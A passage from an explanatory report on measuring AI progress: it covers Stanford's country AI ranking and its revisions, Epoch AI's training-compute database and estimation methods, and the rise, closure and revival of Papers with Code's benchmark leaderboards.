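Several indicators also measure the subject of their pillar only indirectly. The education pillar counts only degree programmes in English, which helps explain why Britain has the most. The public opinion pillar uses social media posts. For responsible AI, the team counts papers submitted to six conferences, which measures how much researchers write about the subject but not how responsibly companies behave.

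None of the 42 indicators is a score on an AI benchmark. The closest are counts of models, such as the number of notable models from each country. The ranking therefore compares how much countries do in AI and gives very little information about how good their systems are.

For 2023, the United States came first with 70.06 points, followed by China with 40.17 and Britain with 27.21. The 30-point gap between the top two is large enough that moderate changes in the weights would not close it. Only about nine points separated Britain in third place from Singapore in tenth, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight adjustments can move these countries up or down. Dividing the figures by population puts Luxembourg first, with 46.84 points, and the United States third, with 27.29.

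### One year, two rankings

A revision in November 2025 showed how sensitive the middle of the table is. The team reduced the 42 indicators to 23 and merged education, workforce and diversity into a single "talent" pillar, according to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*. It then recalculated the earlier results. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025) gives the new places for India and Britain, which differ from the ones that the team had published a year before:

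| Country | Place for 2023, published in 2024 | Place for 2023, published in 2025 | Place for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4th | 7th | 3rd |
| United Kingdom | 3rd | 6th | 5th |

Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) reported that India had climbed four places in a year. That is a fair reading of the new release, which uses one method for both years. Compared with the ranking originally published for the earlier year, however, India rose by only one place. Britain rose by one place under the new method but fell by two compared with the original ranking. The revision alone lowered both countries by three places for the same year, almost as much as India's reported rise.

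Recalculating old years was still the right decision. Without it, readers comparing the 2023 and 2024 results could not have separated changes in the countries from changes in the method. The drawback is that rankings ministers and journalists have already quoted no longer match the ones on the website.

### The case for breadth, and its price

The Index has always been meant to cover many subjects rather than follow a few closely. This makes it useful to people who would not read it for its benchmark charts, such as an education official looking up how many students use AI or an investor looking up funding. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) says that the Index team has briefed companies including IBM and Wells Fargo, and that government agencies around the world have used the team's work.

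Covering many indicators also protects the Index when a data source disappears, whereas a tracker built around that source would have to rebuild or close. The EFF's notebook and the original Papers with Code both supplied the Index with data before the notebook lapsed and Papers with Code closed. The next edition still came out each time, because test results are only one part of a long report and the team could find them elsewhere.

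One drawback is that readers may mistake activity for capability, especially as the activity figures are easier to understand. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reports that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. During 2025, the success rate of AI agents on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from 12 per cent to about 66 per cent. Someone who followed only the number of models might have concluded that progress was slowing.

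Investment is also an unreliable guide to capability. American private investment in AI in 2025 was more than 23 times China's, yet the team found that the gap between the two countries' best models had almost closed. The investment figures leave out much of the Chinese government's spending through its investment funds, which may partly explain the mismatch.

The other price is that series change between editions. Papers are a good example, because the team has counted them since the start:

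- The 2017 report put the growth in yearly AI papers since 1996 at ninefold.
- The 2018 report put it at eightfold, again since 1996.
- The 2019 report gave an increase of more than 300 per cent, or just over fourfold, between 1998 and 2018.

The number of AI papers was rising quickly, but because the starting year changed in 2019, these figures could suggest a decline when read in order. The definition of an AI paper can also affect the counts. In a single report, Shoham and colleagues searched Scopus for the term "Artificial Intelligence" to make the growth chart, but used a set of keywords from Elsevier, which owns Scopus, for the charts by region. By 2024 the country tool was using publication counts from another supplier, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University.

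The investment figures have a similar problem. In 2019 the team reported more than $70 billion of "private AI investment" worldwide, including $34 billion of mergers and acquisitions. The 2024 country tool lists mergers and acquisitions as a separate indicator from private investment, so the two "private investment" figures are not directly comparable.

These changes often improve the data. A better supplier may cover more countries, and a sharper definition may exclude papers that only mention AI in passing. But the changes also make it harder to track AI over many years, which Stanford HAI calls the heart of the Index's mission. The safest way to read a trend is to check the definition in the appendix and take all the points from one edition, preferably the latest, rather than combining numbers from old and new editions.

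### What the Index cannot measure

The AI Index has been open about gaps in its reports from the start. The 2017 report acknowledged that it had not covered race, gender or ways to limit AI's harm to society, as VentureBeat noted. The 2018 report included a section of experts' suggestions about what was missing, and every chapter of the 2019 report ended with a discussion of measurement problems.

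Some gaps in the index have persisted because nobody collects suitable data. Fattorini and colleagues wanted to include the share of businesses that use AI in their country comparison, but the surveys covered too few countries. Opinion surveys were no more suitable, because pollsters do not always repeat them every year and the questions change. The team also asked national statistical offices for the number of graduates, but some sent figures that were incomplete or not detailed enough, and others did not reply.

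Other gaps have grown as AI has become more commercial. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reports that developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold their training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. Independent tests do not always confirm developers' announced scores, and many benchmarks are becoming less useful. Almost all the leading developers publish results on capability tests, but few consistently publish results on safety or fairness. Documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, but the team cannot tell from that count alone how much of the increase came from more harm and how much from better reporting.

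The team sometimes keeps a weak measure on purpose. Fattorini and colleagues included the responsible AI pillar despite its limits, partly because they hoped an obvious gap would encourage other researchers to produce something better.

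## Estimating what went into each model: Epoch AI's database

The AI Index takes its list of notable models from Epoch AI, which keeps a database of individual models and what their developers used to make them. The most important figure in each entry is training compute. Developers often do not publish it, so Epoch's staff estimate it from whatever details they can find. Their methods come from an analysis that OpenAI released in 2018.

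### OpenAI's "AI and Compute"

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 systems. The earliest was AlexNet, the image recogniser that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and the latest were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play board games in 2017. Over those five years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, roughly the pace at which computer chips had improved for decades, it would have grown only sevenfold.

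Where a paper described a model in enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the arithmetic operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips had worked at about a third of their maximum speed. They used both methods for AlexNet. Counting the operations gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The chip method gave 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, based on the developers' report that training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), which are chips built for video games that also suit machine learning. For Neural Architecture Search, a system that designs other models, the estimate from chips was about 40 per cent higher than the one from counting operations.

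Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to estimate compute within a factor of two or three, which was accurate enough to show 300,000-fold growth. Their choice of systems was a bigger weakness. They picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, and with only 15 systems, one or two extreme projects could change the trend.

This soon happened. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the compute used in the largest training runs should have doubled more than ten times between 2018 and 2021, but Lyzhov found less than one doubling. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

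### Three eras in 123 systems

In 2021 Jaime Sevilla and eight other volunteers published a dataset of machine learning models. They began with the number of parameters, which had doubled every 18 to 24 months since 2000, and then turned to compute. To find models, they searched literature reviews, historical accounts, Papers with Code and the most cited papers from leading conferences. They also used data from three similar projects, with permission.

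The main result was a February 2022 paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, in which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, three times as many as any earlier dataset covered. They divided the history into three eras. The second begins with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The third begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, in late 2015, when large companies started to train a few models with about 100 times as much compute as the rest.

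| Period | Models in the estimate | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19, of all sizes | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 months |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72, without the largest | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 16, only the largest | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 months |

Sevilla and colleagues relied partly on judgement to separate the largest models from the others. They first picked out the largest ones by looking at the chart, then chose a statistical threshold that gave nearly the same selection. When they tested a looser threshold, the number of large models rose from 20 to 32, but the doubling time changed only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. Even so, they wrote that they were not confident in the distinction.

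Sevilla and colleagues also tried to explain why their results differed from OpenAI's. When they used only models from the period that Amodei and Hernandez had studied, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the original 3.4. They preferred the explanation that Amodei and Hernandez had drawn one line through two kinds of project, starting with ordinary models and ending with a few very expensive ones, which made the line too steep. Another possible explanation was that growth had slowed after 2017.

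Six members of the group and a software engineer, Edu Roldán, founded Epoch AI in April 2022. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* lists 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees. Collecting data on AI was a large part of their job, whereas the EFF's notebook had been a side project for its two main authors.

### Inside one entry

The database has more than 30 fields for each model. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the fields, uses Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, as its example. The table shows some fields from that example and how many of the database's 3,731 models had an entry for each in late November 2026.

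| Field | Llama 2 70B | Models with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | 18 July 2023 | Nearly 100% |
| Organisation | Meta AI | 98% |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 64% |
| Training compute | 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 38% |
| Training hardware | NVIDIA A100 chips | 32% |
| Number of chips | 1,000 | 23% |
| Training time | 1,728 hours | 15% |
| Cost of compute | $1.1 million, in 2023 dollars | 6% |

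In a notes field, the staff explain how they estimated the training compute, so a reader who disagrees with an assumption can change it and redo the calculation. They calculated 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from the chips and 8.4 × 10²³ from the size of the model and its data, and recorded a figure about halfway between.

Epoch marks some models as notable. Every model in the database must have reliable documentation, and somebody must actually have trained it. To be notable, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model must also meet at least one of these conditions:

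- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- Its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- More than a million people use it each month.
- It was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest, usually on a recognised benchmark.
- It has similar historical significance.
- Epoch's staff consider it equally notable for some other reason.

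Llama 2 70B qualifies for the database through its citations, cost, use and historical significance. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first machines that could learn, qualifies only through its historical significance, although no paper describes it. A theoretical work on the same kind of machine does not qualify, because it includes no trained model.

The rules have changed. Epoch AI's 2024 *Epoch Database Guide* required only 1,000 citations and did not mention cost. In July 2026 the database's main page still gave the 1,000-citation requirement.

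### Confidence and review

Each entry has a confidence rating. Epoch AI's *Estimation* defines three levels, each of which should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time:

- **Confident:** within a factor of 3.
- **Likely:** within a factor of 10.
- **Speculative:** within a factor of about 31.

A Speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP means anything from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶, an almost 1,000-fold range. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is Speculative because the staff had to rely on second-hand reports about the chips and the training time. Each model has a single rating for parameters, dataset size and compute, based on whichever is least certain.

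Epoch introduced the 90 per cent ranges in June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. Before then, the ratings depended on how many assumptions the staff had made, so users could tell that one figure was less certain than another, but not by how much.

Under the 2024 guide, Epoch's staff and contractors can add models directly, while outsiders fill in a public form, which the database manager reviews. Reviewers check that the required fields are complete and that the numbers look reasonable compared with similar models from the same year. They do not have to redo every calculation, but the guide advises them to check several entries from a new contributor thoroughly. If reviewers find a mistake they cannot correct, they mark the entry "Wrong", which removes it from the list of notable models.

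Epoch also offered to pay people who identified missing models, and it now runs a weekly automated search for new releases. The EFF's notebook had neither. By early 2022, outsiders had suggested few corrections to the original dataset, which could mean either that the figures were right or that few people had checked them.

### Two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B

Epoch's staff use a developer's own figure for training compute if there is one. Otherwise they normally use one of two formulas. For most language models, counting the operations comes down to:

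training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes, usually words or parts of words. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so the total is about six. If the developer goes through the data more than once, the tokens count each time.

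The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so utilisation in large training runs is typically 30 to 50 per cent.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has enough public documentation for both. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, gives its size as 405 billion parameters. Its design is "dense", meaning that it uses all of its parameters for every token. It learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, according to Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*. Counting operations therefore gives:

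6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

For the hardware estimate, the model's information sheet, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, says that training took 30.84 million hours of work by NVIDIA H100 chips. This is equivalent to running 16,384 chips for 78 days. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the number format that Meta used. Meta put utilisation at about 40 per cent during the main part of the training. The result is:

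(30.84 × 10⁶ hours) × (3,600 seconds per hour) × (989 × 10¹² FLOP per second) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware estimate is 16 per cent higher than the count, a small difference given that even an estimate rated Confident may be off by a factor of three. The two would agree if average utilisation were about 35 per cent. It may well have been that low, because some chip-hours could have gone on restarts after failures or later stages of training.

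If Meta had not published its utilisation, assuming the usual range of 30 to 50 per cent would have given an estimate between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Wrongly assuming that Meta used FP8, a less precise number format, would have caused a larger error. The H100 is twice as fast in FP8, so the estimate would have doubled.

This is why Epoch prefers to count operations when it has enough information. However, counting can produce large errors for a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. If such a model had 400 billion parameters but used 20 billion for each token, putting 400 billion into the formula would make the estimate 20 times too high.

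Both estimates also cover only the final training run. Developers usually train many smaller or unsuccessful versions first but rarely report them, so the database understates the computation needed to produce a model. Epoch's documentation is unclear about fine-tuning, the extra training that can turn a general language model into a chat assistant. *Records* counts it as part of training compute, but *Estimation* puts it in a separate column.

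### The size of the database

The database contained over 700 notable models in 2023 and 1,128 in late November 2026, an increase of about 60 per cent. The larger totals of over 3,500 models in April 2026 and 3,731 in late November include every model that Epoch records, so they are not comparable with the 2023 figure. The number of training compute estimates, which rose from 123 in the 2022 paper to 1,429, is a better measure of the work involved.

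Coverage is uneven. In June 2026 the database had 3,306 models from after 2010 and 215 from before. Epoch looked for early models mainly in textbooks and reviews, so the database's selection from the first 60 years depends largely on what later authors considered important.

### How fast compute has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The table compares this with earlier estimates, each converted into a yearly growth rate and a doubling time.

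| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known, expensive systems | 2012 to 2017 | About 10× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Only the largest | 2015 to 2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
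| Epoch AI, 2026 | Most advanced language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

The gap between tenfold and fivefold annual growth widens quickly. On OpenAI's figures, the largest training run of 2017 took about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Seven more years of tenfold growth would have brought the largest run to 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP by late 2024. As of September 2026, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of, for the language model Grok 4, had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 3,000 times less. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could last for "several more years" and that cost would eventually limit it, but they had not predicted seven more years of tenfold growth.

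The estimates in the table differ mostly because the researchers chose different models. Language models grew especially fast after 2017 because they started small. They caught up with the largest models of other kinds around 2020, and growth among the biggest then slowed to about fivefold a year.

When Epoch AI updated its analysis in 2024, it left out AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master because most of their compute had gone into simulating games to learn from. Excluding these two systems raised the estimated growth in compute since about 2018, for models that ranked in the top ten at release, from 3.3-fold to 4.2-fold a year. Over five years, the faster rate produces more than three times as much growth.

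In the same update, Epoch tested whether its trend could have predicted later models. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Growth of four- to fivefold a year implied 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10²⁵. The test was unfair because the growth rate came partly from data on GPT-4 and other recent models. When Epoch used only data from before GPT-3, the growth rates ranged from 3.2-fold a year for all notable models to 6.9-fold for the largest. These rates imply between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a much wider range that still includes Epoch's estimate.

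### When developers stop publishing

The method depends on developers describing their work, but Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index found that they now say less about their most capable models. As early as 2022, Sevilla and colleagues listed unpublished large models as one possible reason for the apparent slowdown among the biggest models. The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, from 2025. Developers have released many stronger models since, so it may be the largest known only because later runs are secret.

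Only some of the gaps in the database are due to secrecy. Many of the models without a compute figure are minor ones, and their papers may just leave out the details. But secrecy matters most for the largest models, which determine the trend that most readers want to know.

Epoch has several ways to estimate a model's training compute without the developer's help. One is to work backwards from benchmark scores. Staff take models with known training compute and fit a curve that shows how scores on each benchmark rise with compute. They then use the curves to estimate the compute of a model whose developer has kept it secret. For example, if models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP typically score 70 per cent on a test, a model with the same score was probably trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP.

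This assumes that the secret model's developer was about as efficient as the others. If the developer had found a way to get the same performance from half the compute, the estimate would be twice the true figure. Epoch tries to limit the error by using several benchmarks and comparing models of similar efficiency. It also warns users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

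Epoch AI also used physical evidence, drawing on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona to estimate OpenAI's spending on compute. It gave ranges instead of single figures, and estimated that one training run lasted between 90 and 165 days. That uncertainty alone makes the top of the estimate nearly twice the bottom.

More recently, Epoch has started to estimate the computing power that whole companies use. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. A company total does not depend on what a developer says about each model, but it includes research and the running of finished products, so readers cannot tell from it how much computing power went into any one model.

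### Which models get in

Notable models are not typical of AI models in general. Sevilla and colleagues warned that their dataset favoured academic papers, papers in English, and large, recent models. Epoch AI has also pointed out that smaller models are less likely to count as notable or to have public documentation.

If the dataset leaves out small models equally in every period, all the averages are too high but the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate changes when the selection differs over time. For example, old papers with few citations are harder to find than new ones, so adding every obscure model that the staff could find would lower the recent averages more than the older ones and make growth look slower.

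Under the cost rule, a model that costs enough to train is notable whatever it can do. Expensive models use a lot of compute, so a trend in the compute of notable models partly reflects how Epoch chose them. A new model cannot yet have collected the 5,000 citations that the citation rule requires, so recent models have to qualify in other ways, often through their cost or benchmark scores.

Epoch's main answer has been to report trends for the largest models separately. In 2024 it replaced the threshold from the 2022 paper with a simpler rule, which counted a model as "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. Missing small models don't affect such a list. Epoch tried list lengths from one to 20 models and found that the growth rate changed little. That is reassuring, because its pages now use different lengths. *Records* defines the frontier as the top five,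 while the main database page still used the top ten in July 2026. The rule reduces the problem of selection, but secrecy remains a problem because a missing large model would still distort the result.

### Compute and capability

Two models with similar training compute can have very different abilities. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, but it could write essays, translate and answer questions, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go.

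Amodei and Hernandez listed important results that had needed little compute, including the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. The model in the original 2017 paper used about 900 times less compute than a translation system Google had built the year before. A tracker that ranked models by compute alone would have put the Transformer far down the list, even though it was one of the decade's most influential inventions.

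Compute is still worth tracking. In 2024, Epoch called it "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have" and estimated that larger scale explained about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. By that estimate, a record of compute does not account for about a third of the improvement.

Epoch's estimate of compute growth is a single rate for the whole period since 2020, so it does not show the recent acceleration in AI capabilities. In September 2024, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way.

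### Concentrating on the frontier

On 16 January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) announced that it would prioritise "the very frontier of AI", meaning new models from the leading developers around the world, and pay less attention to the rest. It promised to keep maintaining the full database, which has continued to grow, adding 186 models between mid-June and late November.

The decision makes sense for a small staff, since a few developers produce most of the models that policymakers and journalists ask about. But these models also have the least public information, so Epoch will spend more of its time on its least certain estimates. If it adds ordinary models less thoroughly than before, they will be harder to compare with frontier models, and a change in the trend for all notable models after 2026 may reflect only the change in what Epoch collects.

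## Collecting benchmark results at scale: Papers with Code

Papers with Code tried to collect test results from every branch of machine learning, whereas Epoch AI has narrowed its attention to a few developers' models. Robert Stojnic, chief executive of a small company called Atlas ML, created the site to match papers with their code. Early in 2019 his team added more than 500 *leaderboards*, tables that rank systems by benchmark score, according to Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (2019). By October the site had more than 2,500, Stojnic told the Stanford workshop summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy*.

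Researchers needed such tables because the comparisons inside papers were unreliable. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020) mentions ten language-modelling papers submitted to the same 2018 conference. Each compared a new method with older ones using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The scores of the best older method differed by more than 50 points from paper to paper. Similarly weak comparisons had earlier led Rodrigo Benenson to build his tables for computer vision.

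### How the site stored a result

Papers with Code broke each result into four parts: task, dataset, metric and score. Kardas and colleagues, who included Stojnic, give three examples from the paper on EfficientNet, an image recogniser from Google:

| Task | Dataset | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | ImageNet | Top-1 accuracy | 84.4% |
| Image classification | ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy | 97.1% |
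| Image classification | Stanford Cars | Accuracy | 94.7% |

The first three parts identify a leaderboard, and the fourth determines the paper's rank on it. One-guess and five-guess results on ImageNet therefore have separate rankings, whereas the EFF's notebook labelled its ImageNet column only "Error". The site's files could also include the model's name, the paper's title and date, and links to code. A task could contain subtasks, much like the problems in the EFF's notebook.

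The format allowed only one date per row, so a score from a paper's later revision could end up under the date of the first version, the error that the EFF had tried to avoid. The system also relied on everyone using the same names for tasks, datasets and metrics, but Kabongo, D'Souza and Auer (2021), in *Automated Mining of Leaderboards for Empirical AI Research*, found that these names varied in the data they downloaded from the site. If two volunteers used different names for one metric, they could split a single leaderboard in two.

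### Filling the tables

Stojnic's team started with existing lists. They wrote small programs to copy results from the EFF's notebook and from two lists on GitHub, NLP-progress and RedditSota. NLP-progress, which volunteers maintained by hand, covered the best results in language processing. RedditSota listed the best method for various tasks across machine learning. Other programs copied the official leaderboards of individual benchmarks, including SQuAD for reading and Cityscapes for street scenes.

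The EFF had published its data under a licence that allows reuse with credit, so people could keep using the results after it stopped updating the notebook, but someone else had to continue the tables.

Volunteers did much of this work. They opened a paper on the site and entered its results, which other users could review and correct. Kardas and colleagues counted more than 33,000 machine learning papers posted online in 2019, and the number was growing by about 50 per cent a year. Papers in the data that Kabongo and colleagues used appeared on about four leaderboards on average. If only half of the 2019 papers had reported that many results, volunteers would have had to make about 66,000 entries for that year alone.

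### The AxCell experiment

In 2020 Kardas and colleagues published AxCell, a program that reads results out of papers. It works on the source files in which authors write their papers, because these preserve the layout of tables better than PDFs do. The program has five main steps:

1. It finds the tables and discards those that contain no results, such as lists of settings.
2. It labels the cells that contain words as the name of a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, somebody else's model or something else.
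3. For each number, it gathers clues from the same row and column, the caption, the abstract and the rest of the text.
4. It uses the clues to estimate which existing leaderboard the number belongs to.
5. It removes other people's models and doubtful matches, then keeps only the paper's best score for each leaderboard.

Kardas and colleagues compared AxCell with an earlier program from IBM on papers about language processing. They used two measures. *Precision* is the share of the extracted records that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the true records that the program finds. The F1 score combines the two:

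F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives "micro" scores, which pool all the records, so leaderboards with many results have more weight. A complete record counts as correct only if all four of its parts are correct.

| Test | Program | Precision | Recall | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 leaderboards, complete records | IBM | 6.8 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 77 leaderboards, complete records | AxCell | 27.4 | 24.4 | 25.8 |
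| 77 leaderboards, score ignored | IBM | 53.4 | 66.3 | 59.2 |
| 77 leaderboards, score ignored | AxCell | 65.8 | 58.5 | 61.9 |
| 3,445 leaderboards, complete records | AxCell | 37.4 | 23.2 | 28.7 |

AxCell's F1 of 25.8 was more than three times the IBM program's 7.5. Nearly all of the improvement came from picking out the right number, since the two programs were about equally good at recognising which leaderboards a paper belonged on. Part of the gain may be because AxCell used the papers' source files, while the IBM program had to work from PDFs.

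A score of 25.8 was far too low for the program to run unattended. At AxCell's rates, processing a set of papers with 1,000 results would add about 890 records to the site, of which 244 would be correct and about 650 wrong, and would miss 756 of the true results. The wrong entries would be especially harmful on a leaderboard, because a single false score at the top hides the real state of the art.

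Kardas and colleagues also traced where the program's errors arose when it processed papers on semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. The program extracted only 28.6 per cent of the true records correctly and lost 43 per cent by matching a number to the wrong leaderboard, often because it confused a benchmark's validation set, which developers use to tune their models, with its test set.

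On the live site, AxCell therefore only made suggestions, which is much easier. When a person selected a number in a table, the program proposed the five most likely leaderboards. In tests on correctly labelled tables, one version included the right leaderboard in its five suggestions for 81 per cent of speech recognition results and 97 per cent of segmentation results. Its first suggestion was right for only 67 and 72 per cent respectively.

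Later programs can look much better than earlier ones because they extract less. Kabongo and colleagues reported an F1 of 93.0 in 2021, but their program identified only the task, dataset and metric, not the score. They also excluded every leaderboard with fewer than five papers.

### Gaps in the tables

Papers with Code was the largest collection of its kind, but it appears to have missed most state-of-the-art results. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) checked 20 of the site's datasets against the research literature and estimated that it had captured only 32.6 per cent of the papers with such results. Because the sample was small, the true share could be quite different.

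Many of the leaderboards also had few results. Ott and colleagues examined 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language processing, and only 51 per cent had results from three or more dates. Just 654 had at least five successive records over a year or more, which was their minimum for studying the shape of a trend. Some of the others were tests that few researchers used. For the rest, a reader could not tell from the table whether researchers had abandoned the benchmark or volunteers had stopped entering results.

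The scores on a full leaderboard were not always comparable either. Stojnic and two other speakers at the 2019 workshop noted that researchers used different data, preparation and training methods, which made it hard to compare models even on the same benchmark. The four-part record does not show these differences. For example, a model trained on millions of extra photographs can beat one trained only on ImageNet's pictures, even if its design is no better.

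Leaderboards also usually include only the stronger method when a paper presents two, as Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025) point out in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards*. Readers therefore learn little from the tables about what failed, or about a slightly weaker method that might be much cheaper to run.

### Who used the data

The AI Index drew on Papers with Code in at least two editions. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* linked to the site's leaderboards for ImageNet and for two semantic segmentation benchmarks. On its ImageNet chart, the Index team plotted models that used extra training data separately. The report's page on generating images in the style of CIFAR-10 mistakenly linked to a leaderboard for classifying images from CIFAR-100, a different task on a different dataset.

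Two years later, the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) named Papers with Code as the source of two charts on LibriSpeech, a speech recognition benchmark made from audiobooks. The lowest error rates were 1.4 per cent on clear recordings and 2.6 per cent on harder ones. For its best-known series, on ImageNet, the AI Index (2021) team searched the literature themselves, and warned that researchers report ImageNet results in many ways.

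Other researchers depended more heavily on Papers with Code. The volunteers behind Epoch's first dataset searched the site for models, and Ott and colleagues based their whole study on it. Timmer and colleagues list five datasets that other teams built from the site's entries to develop programs like AxCell, which were meant to replace the site's volunteers. Only one of those teams had a person correct the entries, so mistakes by the site's volunteers could end up in the tests for these programs.

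### Purchase and closure

Facebook bought Atlas ML in December 2019. The price was never disclosed, but International Business Times reported speculation that it was about $40 million. At first Facebook developed the site further. Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) announced a checklist for publishing research software, which became part of the submission process at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Several of AxCell's developers, including Stojnic, were working at Facebook when they published it.

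Meta, formerly Facebook, shut down Papers with Code without notice on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to Codesota, which is trying to replace the site and so has an interest in stressing the loss. By 26 July, the site redirected to its GitHub page. Codesota counts 9,327 leaderboards, 5,628 datasets and 79,817 links between papers and code that the site no longer provides.

The most direct account of the decline comes from a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News who said he had handled the purchase for Facebook and managed the team afterwards. In a June 2026 discussion with the Hugging Face engineer Niels Rogge (Niels, 2026), he wrote that the company had abandoned the site's original mission and "let the original community resource rot". He did not say who had decided to close the site, or why.

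Trending Papers, the Hugging Face page that took over the site's address, links popular papers to their code but has no leaderboards. It therefore lacks the table of LibriSpeech error rates that the AI Index used. The leaderboard links in the 2019 edition of the Index no longer work as intended.

The data survive in public archives on GitHub and Hugging Face, with files from the end of July 2025. Their licence allows anyone to reuse them, and volunteers have used the archive to rebuild the tables on a site called Papers With Code 2. Results published since the closure have to be added separately.

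### The 2026 revival

In Rogge's revival, AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and he checks the results. When someone submits a paper, the software adds its subject, code and scores. He also accepts blog posts and software pages, since developers no longer announce every important model in a paper.

Some of the new features address weaknesses of the old tables. A leaderboard can show several metrics side by side, such as the accuracy and speed of a speech recogniser. For tests of coding agents, the site also reports on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Two agents that use the same model can score differently if their harnesses differ.

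The AI agents of 2026 are far more capable than AxCell, but Rogge has not published their error rate on this task. As long as he checks every result, his own time limits how fast the site can grow. He began with models that work with Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, and with influential papers that he already knew to be state of the art. This is a sensible way to start, but it favours openly released models and well-known work. The revival's first week produced about 3,000 results, only a third of the number of leaderboards on the old site.

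Researchers have meanwhile turned to smaller collections. To find the benchmarks that the industry follows most closely, *Harder Than the Task* (2026) used lists from Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Together, the two lists contained 106 benchmarks in October 2026. The study also found 6,181 papers at leading conferences since 2023 whose main contribution was a new benchmark or another way of testing AI.

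## Keeping scores comparable as tests wear out

Even a complete and accurate table of scores soon goes out of date. Systems reach the top of the scale, test questions leak into training data, some questions turn out to be faulty, and the human baseline changes when someone tests a different group of people.

### Saturation

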